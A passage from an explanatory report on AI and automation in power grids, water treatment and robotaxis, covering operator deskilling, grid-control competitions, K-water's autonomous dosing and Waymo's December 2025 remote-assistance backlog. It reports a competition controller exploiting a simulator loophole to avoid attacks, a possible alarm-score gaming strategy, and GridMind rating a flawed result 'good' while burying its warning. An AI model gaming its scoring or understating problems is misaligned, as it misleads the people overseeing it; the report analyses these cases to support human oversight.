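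The Optimizer crossed that boundary in May 2024, when it began to recommend activations, nearly a year before it began to carry them out. Requiring human approval again would therefore not necessarily restore operators' awareness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for classifying breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists made every final decision, yet the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong, and the least experienced group's fell from 80% to 20%.

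Workplaces may differ from experiments. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they had not found the predicted trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Professional crews have colleagues, procedures and several sources of information, which may compensate for some loss of awareness. Nobody has published a comparable test of Swissgrid's operators, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

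### Do professionals lose their skills?

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. It includes only examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

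Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients also differed, although the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics.

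The study is a reason to worry that experienced grid operators might lose skill within months, but it can't be used to estimate their loss. During a colonoscopy, the doctor still performs the visual search when the AI is on. A grid operator stops predicting shortages and choosing among offers when the autopilot is on, which could make the loss of skill worse. On the other hand, an operator who takes over has minutes to think and can consult a colleague.

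An older study of conventional automation in aviation is closer to the operator's task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, which make up almost all the work of balancing a grid. They had difficulty keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments.

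### Freed attention and regular practice

The case for automation is that operators' time is better spent on work other than ordering reserves every quarter of an hour. Swissgrid says the autopilot has freed its operators for other tasks. An operator who no longer has to compare prices may notice an overloaded line sooner.

Another simulator study, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), partly supports this. Casner and Schooler repeatedly asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about. With more automation, the share of their thoughts devoted to planning ahead and other broad questions about the flight rose from 29% to 56%. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with it. Freed attention therefore helps most when the operator has a specific second task, such as checking tomorrow's line closures.

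Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators reported that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant. Their answers resemble the early reception of Swissgrid's prototype, though the sample is too small to represent the profession and the survey measured attitudes rather than performance.

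Bainbridge recommended that operators preserve their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, by practising on a simulator. She also pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has imagined. Training therefore has to teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to known ones.

Balancing is slow enough for operators to practise on the real grid. If they ran the tertiary reserve by hand for one hour a day, and the saving were spread evenly over time, Swissgrid would give up a twenty-fourth of it, or about €830,000 a year. It could choose calm hours, when a mistake would do little harm. Operators would learn little in those hours about days like 2 March, so they would also need a simulator that replays the forecasts, prices and imbalances of difficult days and lets them make decisions without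 the AI. Swissgrid could also use their results to check how well its manual fallback still works.

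## Experiments with AI that reroutes power and warns its operators

An automatic controller would be easier to supervise if it warned its operators before it failed. Researchers led by the French transmission company RTE have tested this idea on simulated grids. In 2019 they started a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants built controllers to keep the power on. In 2021 they began scoring the controllers' warnings as well.

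Most of the leading entrants have used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more rewards for good results. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that such software cannot learn by trial and error on a physical grid. The organisers therefore built Grid2Op, a free simulator in which a controller can cause thousands of blackouts without harming anyone.

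### A week on a simulated grid

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which drew more than 300 participants. Each scenario lasts a week, divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the controller receives the state of the grid, including the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each substation, and how long any disconnected line has been out. It can then do nothing, change how the grid is connected, or change how much power stations produce. Changing the connections costs almost nothing, but changing production is expensive.

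A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. Planned maintenance takes other lines out of service, and in one of the competition's two tracks a program called the opponent cuts heavily loaded lines at random times. The scenario ends early if customers at any substation lose power.

The score for a scenario runs from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. A controller gets 0 if it does as well as one that never acts, and 80 if it completes the week. It can earn the last 20 points only by also reducing operating costs, and no entrant earned any of them.

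### Too many switchings to try them all

Most of the cheap actions take place inside substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are metal bars that connect lines, generators and customers. Suppose lines 1 and 2 bring in 70 and 60 MW, and lines 3 and 4 carry away 90 and 40 MW, but line 3 can safely carry only 80. If the controller connects lines 1 and 3 to one busbar and lines 2 and 4 to the other, line 3 carries 70 MW and line 4 carries 60. In practice, this also changes flows elsewhere, so the controller has to check that it has not overloaded a distant line.

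A substation with ten connections can be arranged in 512 ways, and the competition grid had more than 70,000 possible switchings at each step. A computer that simulates 1,000 switchings a second would need about 70 seconds to try them all. But some problems take several switchings in a row, and trying all of the roughly 343 trillion sequences of three would take the same computer almost 11,000 years. Entrants had only 30 minutes of computing time for all 24 test weeks, or less than 0.04 seconds a step.

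The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, cut the list of possible switching actions to 1,000 useful ones. It then trained a neural network to pick out promising ones, rewarding it simply for keeping the grid running longer. A simulator tested the network's suggestions before the controller chose one. All the leading teams also had a rule that the controller would act only when a line was close to its limit, which saved computing time for those moments.

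Baidu's controller scored an average of 59.26 in the track with the opponent, compared with about 25 for the organisers' rule-based program. It also won the other track, which varied the share of renewable energy, with 51.06. The runner-up in that track used no learning. It tried a fixed list of 200 switchings in the simulator and scored 49.32. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that this result limits how much of the success they can credit to machine learning. All the learning-based controllers in the top ten also relied on the simulator to check their choices.

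### A controller that has to ask for help

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), by the RTE researchers, argues that a fully autonomous grid "falls short" for such a large and critical system, and proposes software that reduces operators' mental load. But an assistant that raises an alarm at every overload would add to that load.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 competition, which gave each controller an attention budget of at most 3 units. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day. A controller with less than 1 unit left couldn't raise an alarm.

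Suppose a controller has a full budget at noon on Monday and raises three alarms in the next hour, all about overloads that it then fixes by itself. It needs about 16 hours to recover one unit, so it can't raise another alarm until early Tuesday. If the grid fails at 10 p.m. on Monday, the operator gets no warning.

An alarm also has to name one of three areas of the grid. The ideal time for it is 35 minutes before the blackout, which gives the operator time to study the problem. An alarm more than an hour ahead doesn't count because it is too vague, and one in the last ten minutes comes too late. In between, an alarm *m* minutes before the blackout scores

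100 × (1 − ((*m* − 35) / 25)²) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for the right area and about two-thirds for a wrong one. For example, an alarm 20 minutes ahead earns 64 points for the right area and 42.7 for a wrong one. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the published scores fit the version with it.)

A blackout without a valid alarm gets an alarm score of −200, and a week without a blackout gets 100. The alarm score makes up 30% of a scenario's total, so Monday night's blackout, which came without a warning, would take 60 points off the total, while a perfect warning would have added 30.

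The scheme penalizes false alarms only indirectly. A controller that keeps the grid running all week gets 100 points however many alarms it raises, so it could raise a needless one every 16 hours without losing points. It might also earn points by raising an alarm and then deliberately letting the grid fail at the right moment. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the leading entries' failures and did not find it.

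### How good the warnings were

The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. The table shows the winner's best alarm in each failure, with the area worked out from the published scores.

| Time before the blackout | Area | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Wrong | 56 |
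| 40 minutes | Wrong | 64 |
| 35 minutes | Right | 100 |
| 35 minutes | Wrong | 66.7 |
| 20 minutes | Wrong | 42.7 |
| 10 minutes (three failures) | Not scored | −200 each |

All four of the runner-up's valid warnings also named the wrong area, so only one of the nine was right. Guessing would have produced about three correct answers. Nine warnings are too few to show that the controllers were worse than chance, but an operator could not have relied on them to know where to look.

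The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. An operator would have responded to about 16 alarms for each blackout that came with a useful warning. One alarm every day and a half is a tolerable workload, but people may stop taking alarms seriously if most are false.

The winner raised an alarm only if it could not find a sequence of up to four actions that would clear the overload. The runner-up relied more on simple rules, such as checking for overloads and missing lines. It had less than one unit of its attention budget left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January scenario, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no budget left for another.

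Marot and colleagues also tested how the controller's ability affects its alarms. They attached a simple alarm, which goes off when one line is out and another is overloaded, to two controllers and ran both through the same 24 scenarios, each a month long. Both controllers failed every scenario. The alarm gave a valid warning in 14 of the failures when the controller did nothing, but in only 10 when the controller was capable. When they added a simulation of what would happen if the opponent cut another line, the counts rose to 21 for the inactive controller and 13 for the capable one.

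The capable controller fixed many of the problems that set off the alarm, so those alarms wasted the attention budget. Its failures had more complicated causes. A company that upgrades its controller may therefore find that its old warning system no longer works well, even though blackouts have become rarer. The company would need to test the two together after each upgrade.

Sudden line losses are also hard to predict 35 minutes ahead, because they are random. A later scoring scheme in Grid2Op deals with this by having the controller raise alerts about particular lines. After a blackout, the software checks whether the controller had raised alerts for the lines recently attacked. An operator can act on such an alert, for example by starting another power station before a storm reaches the line.

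No human operators took part in the 2021 competition, and the alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The results therefore measure whether a warning came in time, but not whether a person could have used it to prevent the blackout. The budget also assumes that the operator deals with a single controller. If many controllers call on the same few people, their requests can form a queue, as happened with San Francisco's robotaxis in December 2025.

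### A loophole in the 2026 competition

The competitions are now part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries in the project's 2026 challenge. The controller completed 706 of 764 practice weeks, compared with 152 when no action was taken, and 189 of 208 in the final test.

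It does this by simulating the next ten minutes for each candidate action before choosing one, without a learned decision rule. The candidates come from optimisation software and lists of useful switchings. One of the optimisation programs completed only 70 weeks when it ran the grid alone, fewer than doing nothing. It still helped the full controller, which could reject its proposals after simulating them. When the team removed the program, the number of completed weeks fell from 706 to 631.

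The team had tried adding learned components but found no detectable benefit. Some of these models tried to predict whether the grid would survive line losses 3 to 17 hours ahead. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, they ranked the better one higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues caution that this result applies only to the models they tested. Other groups are still developing learned controllers, including the one in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), which is inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero.

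Part of the 2026 controller's success came from a loophole. The simulated opponent attacks a region only when all the lines it can target there are in service. The team therefore had the controller keep one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading allowed. This cut the number of attacks over the 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62.

Storms do not follow such a rule, and a real attacker could take advantage of the missing lines. The controller still completed 679 weeks without the trick, so most of its performance did not depend on it. The team found the loophole deliberately and disclosed it, but a learned controller rewarded for survival could find a similar one by itself, and its developers might mistake the result for skill. Counting attacks as well as blackouts, as this team did, is an easy way to catch the problem.

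### How long a person has to decide

RTE and other AI4REALNET partners want to use AI differently depending on the task. According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), the power grid assistant would recommend actions to operators and learn from their responses. Railway companies are exploring two ways to reschedule delayed trains. In one, the AI reschedules them by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities. In the other, people and AI work out the new schedule together. In air traffic control, an AI would propose or carry out changes to how controllers divide the airspace.

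Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action takes. In the competition grid, a moderately overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes. If the switching takes five minutes, someone has to decide within ten. The 2026 controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, which leaves a person almost the whole ten minutes to review a proposal. But a line carrying more than twice its limit disconnects immediately, so neither a person nor an AI system can save it once the overload begins. Human approval is still feasible for much of this work, as long as operators can understand the proposals. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that operators must be able to audit even a highly effective controller's recommendations.

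### Language models that leave the calculations to other software

Language models can explain a proposal in ordinary words, but they sometimes invent numbers. GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, therefore uses a language model to interpret the operator's question and plan the work, but passes every calculation to an established solver. In Argonne's *GridMind*, one of the developers says the prototype "empowers" operators and doesn't replace them.

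*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) tested six language models that called a solver on standard test grids. On a grid with 118 connection points, all six found the cheapest safe way to supply power every time. The solver did the mathematics, so this mainly shows that the models could call it correctly.

Jin and colleagues' second test left more to the models' judgement by asking which five lines would be most dangerous to lose. Five models gave the same list, with a maximum overload of 137%. The sixth replaced one line on the list and reported a maximum of 165%. If that figure is right, the other five all missed the worst case. The researchers had no reference answer to check against. But a solver can test the loss of each of the grid's 175 lines in turn, so ordinary software could rank them by a fixed rule and leave the language model to explain the result.

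A correct calculation can also be misleading. In one published example, GridMind reported a successful solution in which customers used 4,242 MW but power stations produced only 3,868 MW. It flagged the gap of about 374 MW, suggested possible causes and recommended checking the data, yet rated the solution's quality as good. The warning appeared below the word "converged", where an operator in a hurry could easily miss it.

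The language models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system with almost the same name, studies how new connections would affect a grid and also uses solvers for the calculations. It passed 49 of 56 test cases. That may be good enough for a first draft that an engineer will check, but not for switching lines without approval.

### What the simulations leave out

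A controller in these competitions receives a complete and accurate picture of the grid at every step. In a real control room, a sensor can fail or a message can arrive late. The controller's main safeguard is to test each action in a simulator, and those tests would then start from the wrong state. The safeguard also looks better here than it would in practice, because the competition's grid is itself a simulation that obeys the same equations.

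The simulator runs in five-minute steps and handles voltage control and the balance between supply and demand automatically. The Iberian blackout was a voltage failure, and its last 90 seconds would fit inside a single step. Success in these competitions is therefore no evidence that a controller could have prevented the blackout.

AI controllers have trouble with events outside their training scenarios, even in simulation. In 2020, entrants trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable energy. All seven test weeks that the leading controllers failed to finish in that track had a share of 27% or 32%. The 32% share was only slightly outside the training range, and a real grid can change far more after a war, a heatwave or the closure of a large power station. Better training data would help, but *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from a US national laboratory, lists confidentiality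 agreements over grid data among the main obstacles, along with extreme cases that an AI has not seen in training.

Most of the competitions also assume a single controller, but several companies usually share responsibility for a connected grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark of this kind with several learned controllers on one grid. Two controllers could each make a change that is sensible on its own, but the two changes together could overload a line.

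The simulator models only the power grid. A scenario ends as soon as any customer loses power, whether a hospital or a warehouse, so a controller has no reason to protect one before the other. A power cut also cannot disable the telephone network that carries the controller's commands. Researchers could add these dependencies. To test the warnings, they would also need licensed operators who receive an alarm 35 minutes before a simulated blackout and try to prevent it.

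## South Korea's AI-run water treatment plants

K-water, a state-owned company that supplies treated water to much of South Korea, lets an AI system set valves, pumps and chemical doses without an operator approving each change. The company completed a pilot in April 2022 at its Hwaseong plant, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, and then extended the system to its 43 large plants.

### Eight processes in one loop

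Sensors measure the flow and quality of the water and send their readings to the plant's existing control system, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The AI analyses the readings, calculates new settings and operates the equipment. Shin (2025), in the company presentation *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, says the AI analyses the readings every one to five minutes.

Developers trained separate models for eight treatment processes on one to three years of records. The models use conventional machine-learning methods, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

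| Process | What the models predict or calculate | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Valve opening and the level in the treated-water tank | Inlet valve opening |
| Coagulant dosing | Type of raw water and the dose it needs | Coagulant dose |
| Mixing | Stirring speed | Mixer speed |
| Disinfection | Time in the settling basin and loss of chlorine | Chlorine dose |
| Settling | Amount of sludge | Sludge collector schedule |
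| Filtration and activated carbon (two processes) | Number of filters needed and their water levels | Filter schedule |
| Ozone treatment | Ozone left in the water | Ozone dose |

The AI can run these processes individually or together, so a plant could automate its filters and still set its chemical doses by hand.

### Choosing the coagulant dose

River water carries clay, algae and microbes that are too small to settle by themselves. Most of these particles have a negative charge and repel one another. A coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, neutralises the charge so that the particles clump together. Most clumps sink in a settling basin, and filters catch most of the rest. Too little coagulant leaves the particles apart, while too much can reverse their charge so that they repel one another again.

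Engineers track the result by measuring turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, in units called NTU. *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, a set of lecture slides about Hwaseong, gives a target of 0.5 NTU for water leaving the settling basin.

The system first smooths out brief spikes in the sensor readings. It then classifies the raw water as one of ten types by its turbidity, acidity, temperature and electrical conductivity. A model predicts the dose from past data, and feedback corrects it.

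Suppose a storm raises the river's turbidity from 5 to 60 NTU. The system reclassifies the water from normal to highly turbid and raises the dose from 12 to 20 milligrams per litre. Two hours later, the first of that water leaves the settling basin at 0.7 NTU, so feedback raises the dose a little more. By then, a plant of Hwaseong's size running at full capacity has already dosed more than 20,000 cubic metres of water, which is why the first prediction has to be nearly right.

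The developers began with 26 possible inputs and kept four, after comparing the doses that different combinations produced and consulting staff. Using fewer inputs leaves fewer sensors to fail. But they dropped algae counts even though "excessive algae" is one of the ten water types, so the system has to detect algae indirectly, for example from the water's acidity, which falls as algae take up carbon dioxide.

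In tests on past data, the models for one coagulant scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. If operators chose the past doses themselves, these scores mainly show that the AI can imitate operators, including any habit of adding too much. The scores are also weak evidence of how the models would perform in exceptional floods, which one to three years of records may not include. A sorting method that assigns all water to one of ten types will do so even when the water is unlike anything in its data, unless a separate check flags it.

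### Thirty minutes by hand

Operators who set the dose manually test a sample in the plant's laboratory, compare the result with a table of past cases, choose a dose and check the water afterwards. Shin says this takes over 30 minutes when the water changes suddenly. At full capacity, the Hwaseong plant takes in about 5,400 cubic metres of water every 30 minutes.

K-water's comparison combines two changes, though. The AI replaces a slow laboratory test with a quick prediction, and it also acts without approval. An operator who only had to approve a proposed dose might need two minutes. The 30-minute delay is therefore a good reason to let software calculate the dose, but a weaker reason to let it act alone.

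The workload of reviewing every change is a better argument for autonomy. If the system proposed a change to each of the eight processes every five minutes, an operator would have 96 proposals an hour to review. Few people would check them all properly. K-water could require approval only for unusually large changes in dose, which would leave operators with a manageable number of decisions.

### A simulated plant as a check

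The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT), a government research institute, has added another step, a simulation, before the AI acts. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour. The system tries each prediction in a simulated treatment plant, then uses the result to control the real one.

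This check could catch a dose that fits the statistical pattern but would leave the water cloudy. It works less well if the AI and the simulation share a fault. If a turbidity meter stuck at 5 NTU during a storm, both would use the false reading, and the check would pass a dose that is far too low. An hourly schedule also responds more slowly to a storm than K-water's does, unless the system can recalculate early.

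In a 12-week trial, KICT's system used 6.88% less chemical than previous methods, and turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU. The trial did not cover a full year of floods, algae and cold water, and KICT plans further tests in other conditions.

K-water also has a simulated version of Hwaseong, but Shin says the plan is to use it to help staff make decisions. K-water's published descriptions of its dosing loop do not mention testing each dose in simulation.

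### K-water's savings figures

K-water reports that AI reduced the Hwaseong plant's chemical costs by more than 4% and its electricity costs by more than 5%. The lecture slides give the chemical saving as about 10 million won a year, or $7,200 at the exchange rate Shin uses. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports reductions of 14% for chemicals and 10% for power at the same plant, but does not explain why its figures are higher.

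Shin reports that the whole programme saves $3.15 million a year on inspections, $1.94 million on chemicals and disinfection, $1.44 million on electricity and $0.25 million by preventing accidents. The pilot and expansion cost $34.6 million, so they would pay for themselves in about five years if running costs were negligible. Almost half the saving comes from inspections, where the software monitors equipment for signs of failure and alerts staff. K-water could keep that saving without letting AI set chemical doses.

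All these figures come from K-water or its partners, without enough detail to check them. A year of cleaner river water could also reduce chemical use. K-water could separate the two effects by alternating weeks of AI and manual dosing at the same plant.

A separate government programme shows why such checks matter. *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea spent more than 60 billion won on "smart" sewage plants without setting performance standards. Five of the 17 sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project. This does not contradict K-water's figures, which cover its drinking-water plants.

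### Milwaukee, 1993

In 1993, a water treatment plant in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, run by people without AI, failed to clear turbid water, and Cryptosporidium infection spread through the public water supply. Mac Kenzie, Hoxie and colleagues (1994) investigated the outbreak in *A Massive Outbreak in Milwaukee of Cryptosporidium Infection Transmitted through the Public Water Supply*.

One of the city's two plants had switched to a different coagulant some months earlier. When turbidity rose in late March, staff adjusted the dose but could not control the turbidity. They could not use an instrument that could have helped because it had been installed incorrectly. The treated water reached 1.7 NTU, more than 40 times the 0.04 NTU that the lecture slides give for Hwaseong's treated water. *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that survives normal chlorination, passed through the filters and into people's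 homes.

*Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* dates the failure to about 23 March and the plant's closure to 9 April. Health officials learned of the outbreak only on 5 April, almost two weeks after the failure, when illness was keeping large numbers of hospital workers, teachers and students at home. Staff measured turbidity throughout, but the water met the legal standards of the time, and nobody realised how dangerous it was.

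Part of the delay was biological. Naumova, Egorov and colleagues found in *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* (2003) that older people's emergency visits and hospital admissions followed rises in turbidity by five to six days. A second wave peaked at 13 days and made up about 40% of the additional cases in this group.

Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated that 403,000 people fell ill. They relied on a survey in which people recalled having diarrhoea, and other researchers have argued that such surveys can greatly overestimate the size of an outbreak. Researchers also linked about 50 deaths to the outbreak, mostly of people with AIDS. Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003), in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, put the cost at $96.2 million, about two-thirds of it from lost productivity. Even without adjusting for inflation,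 that is about 50 times the annual chemical savings K-water reports for its whole programme.

A learned controller might have reacted to the turbidity sooner, but its training data would have contained little about the new coagulant. A simple alarm on the treated water, with a strict limit and a clear instruction to stop, might have helped more.

### Time to check, but no recall

Water treatment is far slower than the voltage rise that outpaced Spain's grid operators. Water takes hours to settle and pass through the filters, and then usually sits in a storage tank. An operator who suspects a wrong chemical dose has time to take a sample, call a colleague and change the setting.

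The same delay can hide a mistake. A voltage error quickly disconnects equipment, but badly treated water may look normal, and the pumps keep running. If the first sign is illness five days later, a plant of Hwaseong's size could already have delivered 1.3 million cubic metres. The company could then tell people to boil their water, but only after some had drunk it.

The best place for an independent check is therefore between the filters and the storage tank. A turbidity meter that does not report through the AI could close a valve there when the water is too cloudy. The stored water would maintain the supply while staff looked for the fault. This limit would work whether a person or an AI had chosen the dose.

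Turbidity is an imperfect warning, because clear water can still contain microbes or dissolved poisons. *Dose-response relationships* notes that turbidity generally correlates poorly with microbes, but is a much better guide to them when the same event causes both. A plant also needs regular laboratory tests and separate checks on chlorine. At Hwaseong, ozone treatment is another barrier against parasites, as long as its dose is right too.

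### Who can step in

According to the lecture slides, Hwaseong's operators use the AI selectively and intervene when necessary, which amounts to human supervision. A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water companies, reported after a visit that the plant had 25 employees, working two shifts in teams of four, and described human involvement in the AI's dosing as "minimal".

Blue Dot Network states that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". This is a strange aim for a learned controller, since a crisis is when the water is most likely to differ from the controller's training data. It is also hard to reconcile with the lecture slides, which describe operators as available to intervene. In a strategy presentation, K-water (2025) planned a "stepwise expansion of unmanned autonomous operations", so fewer people may be on site in future.

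Neither K-water nor KICT has published how often operators override the AI, what dose limits it cannot exceed, how often it has made a serious mistake, or what happens when it or its sensors fail. The obvious fallback is the old laboratory test and manual dosing, but staff would need to keep practising them, since supervisors can lose skills they no longer use. The absence of reported failures is weak evidence of safety because K-water has no public record where they would appear.

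### A standard that is still a draft

An international standard could make companies' claims easier to compare. K-water is leading work on ISO 25288, *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* (ISO, 2026). ISO registered the draft on 13 May 2026, and its stated scope covers public and private water companies of all sizes. Joo (2026), in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출*, reported on 27 October that the draft had passed its formal vote and that publication was expected in 2027. No plant can meet the standard until it is finished, and even then the guideline would bind companies only if a law or contract required it.

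K-water first exported the technology to Ho Chi Minh City in April 2026, then signed a contract for a plant in Hanoi that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day. The Hanoi system will predict and control doses of coagulant and chlorine. Models trained on Korean rivers will need new data from Vietnamese ones, including samples from the monsoon season. The buyer could ask K-water for its override and failure records, and insist that a separate turbidity cut-off be in place before the AI sets its first dose.

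## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A driverless taxi that can't determine how to proceed at a junction needs guidance within seconds, whereas K-water's operators usually have hours to question a chemical dose. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, employs remote workers to give that guidance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many Waymo cars to send requests for help at once that the workers fell behind. The waiting cars blocked streets that fire crews, ambulances and buses needed. AI drives these cars, but it had no part in causing the power cut.

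### From dark signals to blocked streets

A fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, although Waymo had detected some dark traffic signals from noon.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to go. If a car is unsure, it can ask a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it. A human therefore approves the car's decision only when the car asks. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from three days after the power cut, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the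 day of the cut, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike" and the backlog delayed the answers.

Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises its passenger service. The table combines this timeline with emergency records from the city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

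| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
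| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for a remote worker. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in about 60 cases.

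The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA warns that staff were too busy to record everything and it is hard to distinguish the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency services, including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. They were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual at the time.

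### The part played by the mobile network

The cars reach their remote workers over mobile networks, which the power cut also weakened. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost contact. Two days after the power cut, a Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this, saying that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*.

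The next day, Waymo blamed the number of requests. It did not mention the network then or in its January answer to the CPUC about the outage. A weak network probably caused some of the delays, but its share is unknown. It can't easily explain the whole backlog, because a broken link delays answers without giving the cars more reasons to send requests.

The timing fits more than one cause. Requests surged almost four hours after the power failed. Mobile masts kept phone calls working for roughly that long in Spain's blackout, so the cars may have been losing signal. But it was also about sunset, when unlit junctions become harder to interpret. Waymo could separate these effects by publishing when each request left a car, reached a worker and received an answer. This matters because extra workers would not help a car that has no signal.

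### A queue that outgrows its staff

Waymo has not published how many requests it received that evening, so the numbers in this example are invented. Only the ratio of cars to workers is realistic. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

Suppose 20 workers answer requests from 800 cars, and each answer takes one minute. The workers can give 1,200 answers an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, or 800 in total. If these arrive at random times, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of less than a second. The workers are idle a third of the time, so the team could look overstaffed.

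Now the traffic signals fail, and each car asks three times an hour. The workers receive 2,400 requests an hour and can still answer only 1,200, so the backlog grows by the difference:

backlog = (2,400 − 1,200) × hours since the signals failed.

After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. After an hour, 1,200 are waiting and the delay is an hour. The backlog keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at this rate. The workers can catch up only if the rate falls below 1.5 requests per car per hour.

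In a real fleet, a waiting car doesn't send another request. The backlog therefore levels off at 400 cars stopped and 400 moving, because the moving cars make only 1,200 requests an hour. At that point, each car drives for an average of 20 minutes and then waits for another 20. The jam builds quickly, with about 250 cars stuck after 20 minutes and 380 after an hour.

A poor mobile connection would make this worse. If slow video doubled the time for each answer to two minutes, the workers could give only 600 answers an hour, too few even for the 800 requests an hour that come in on a normal day.

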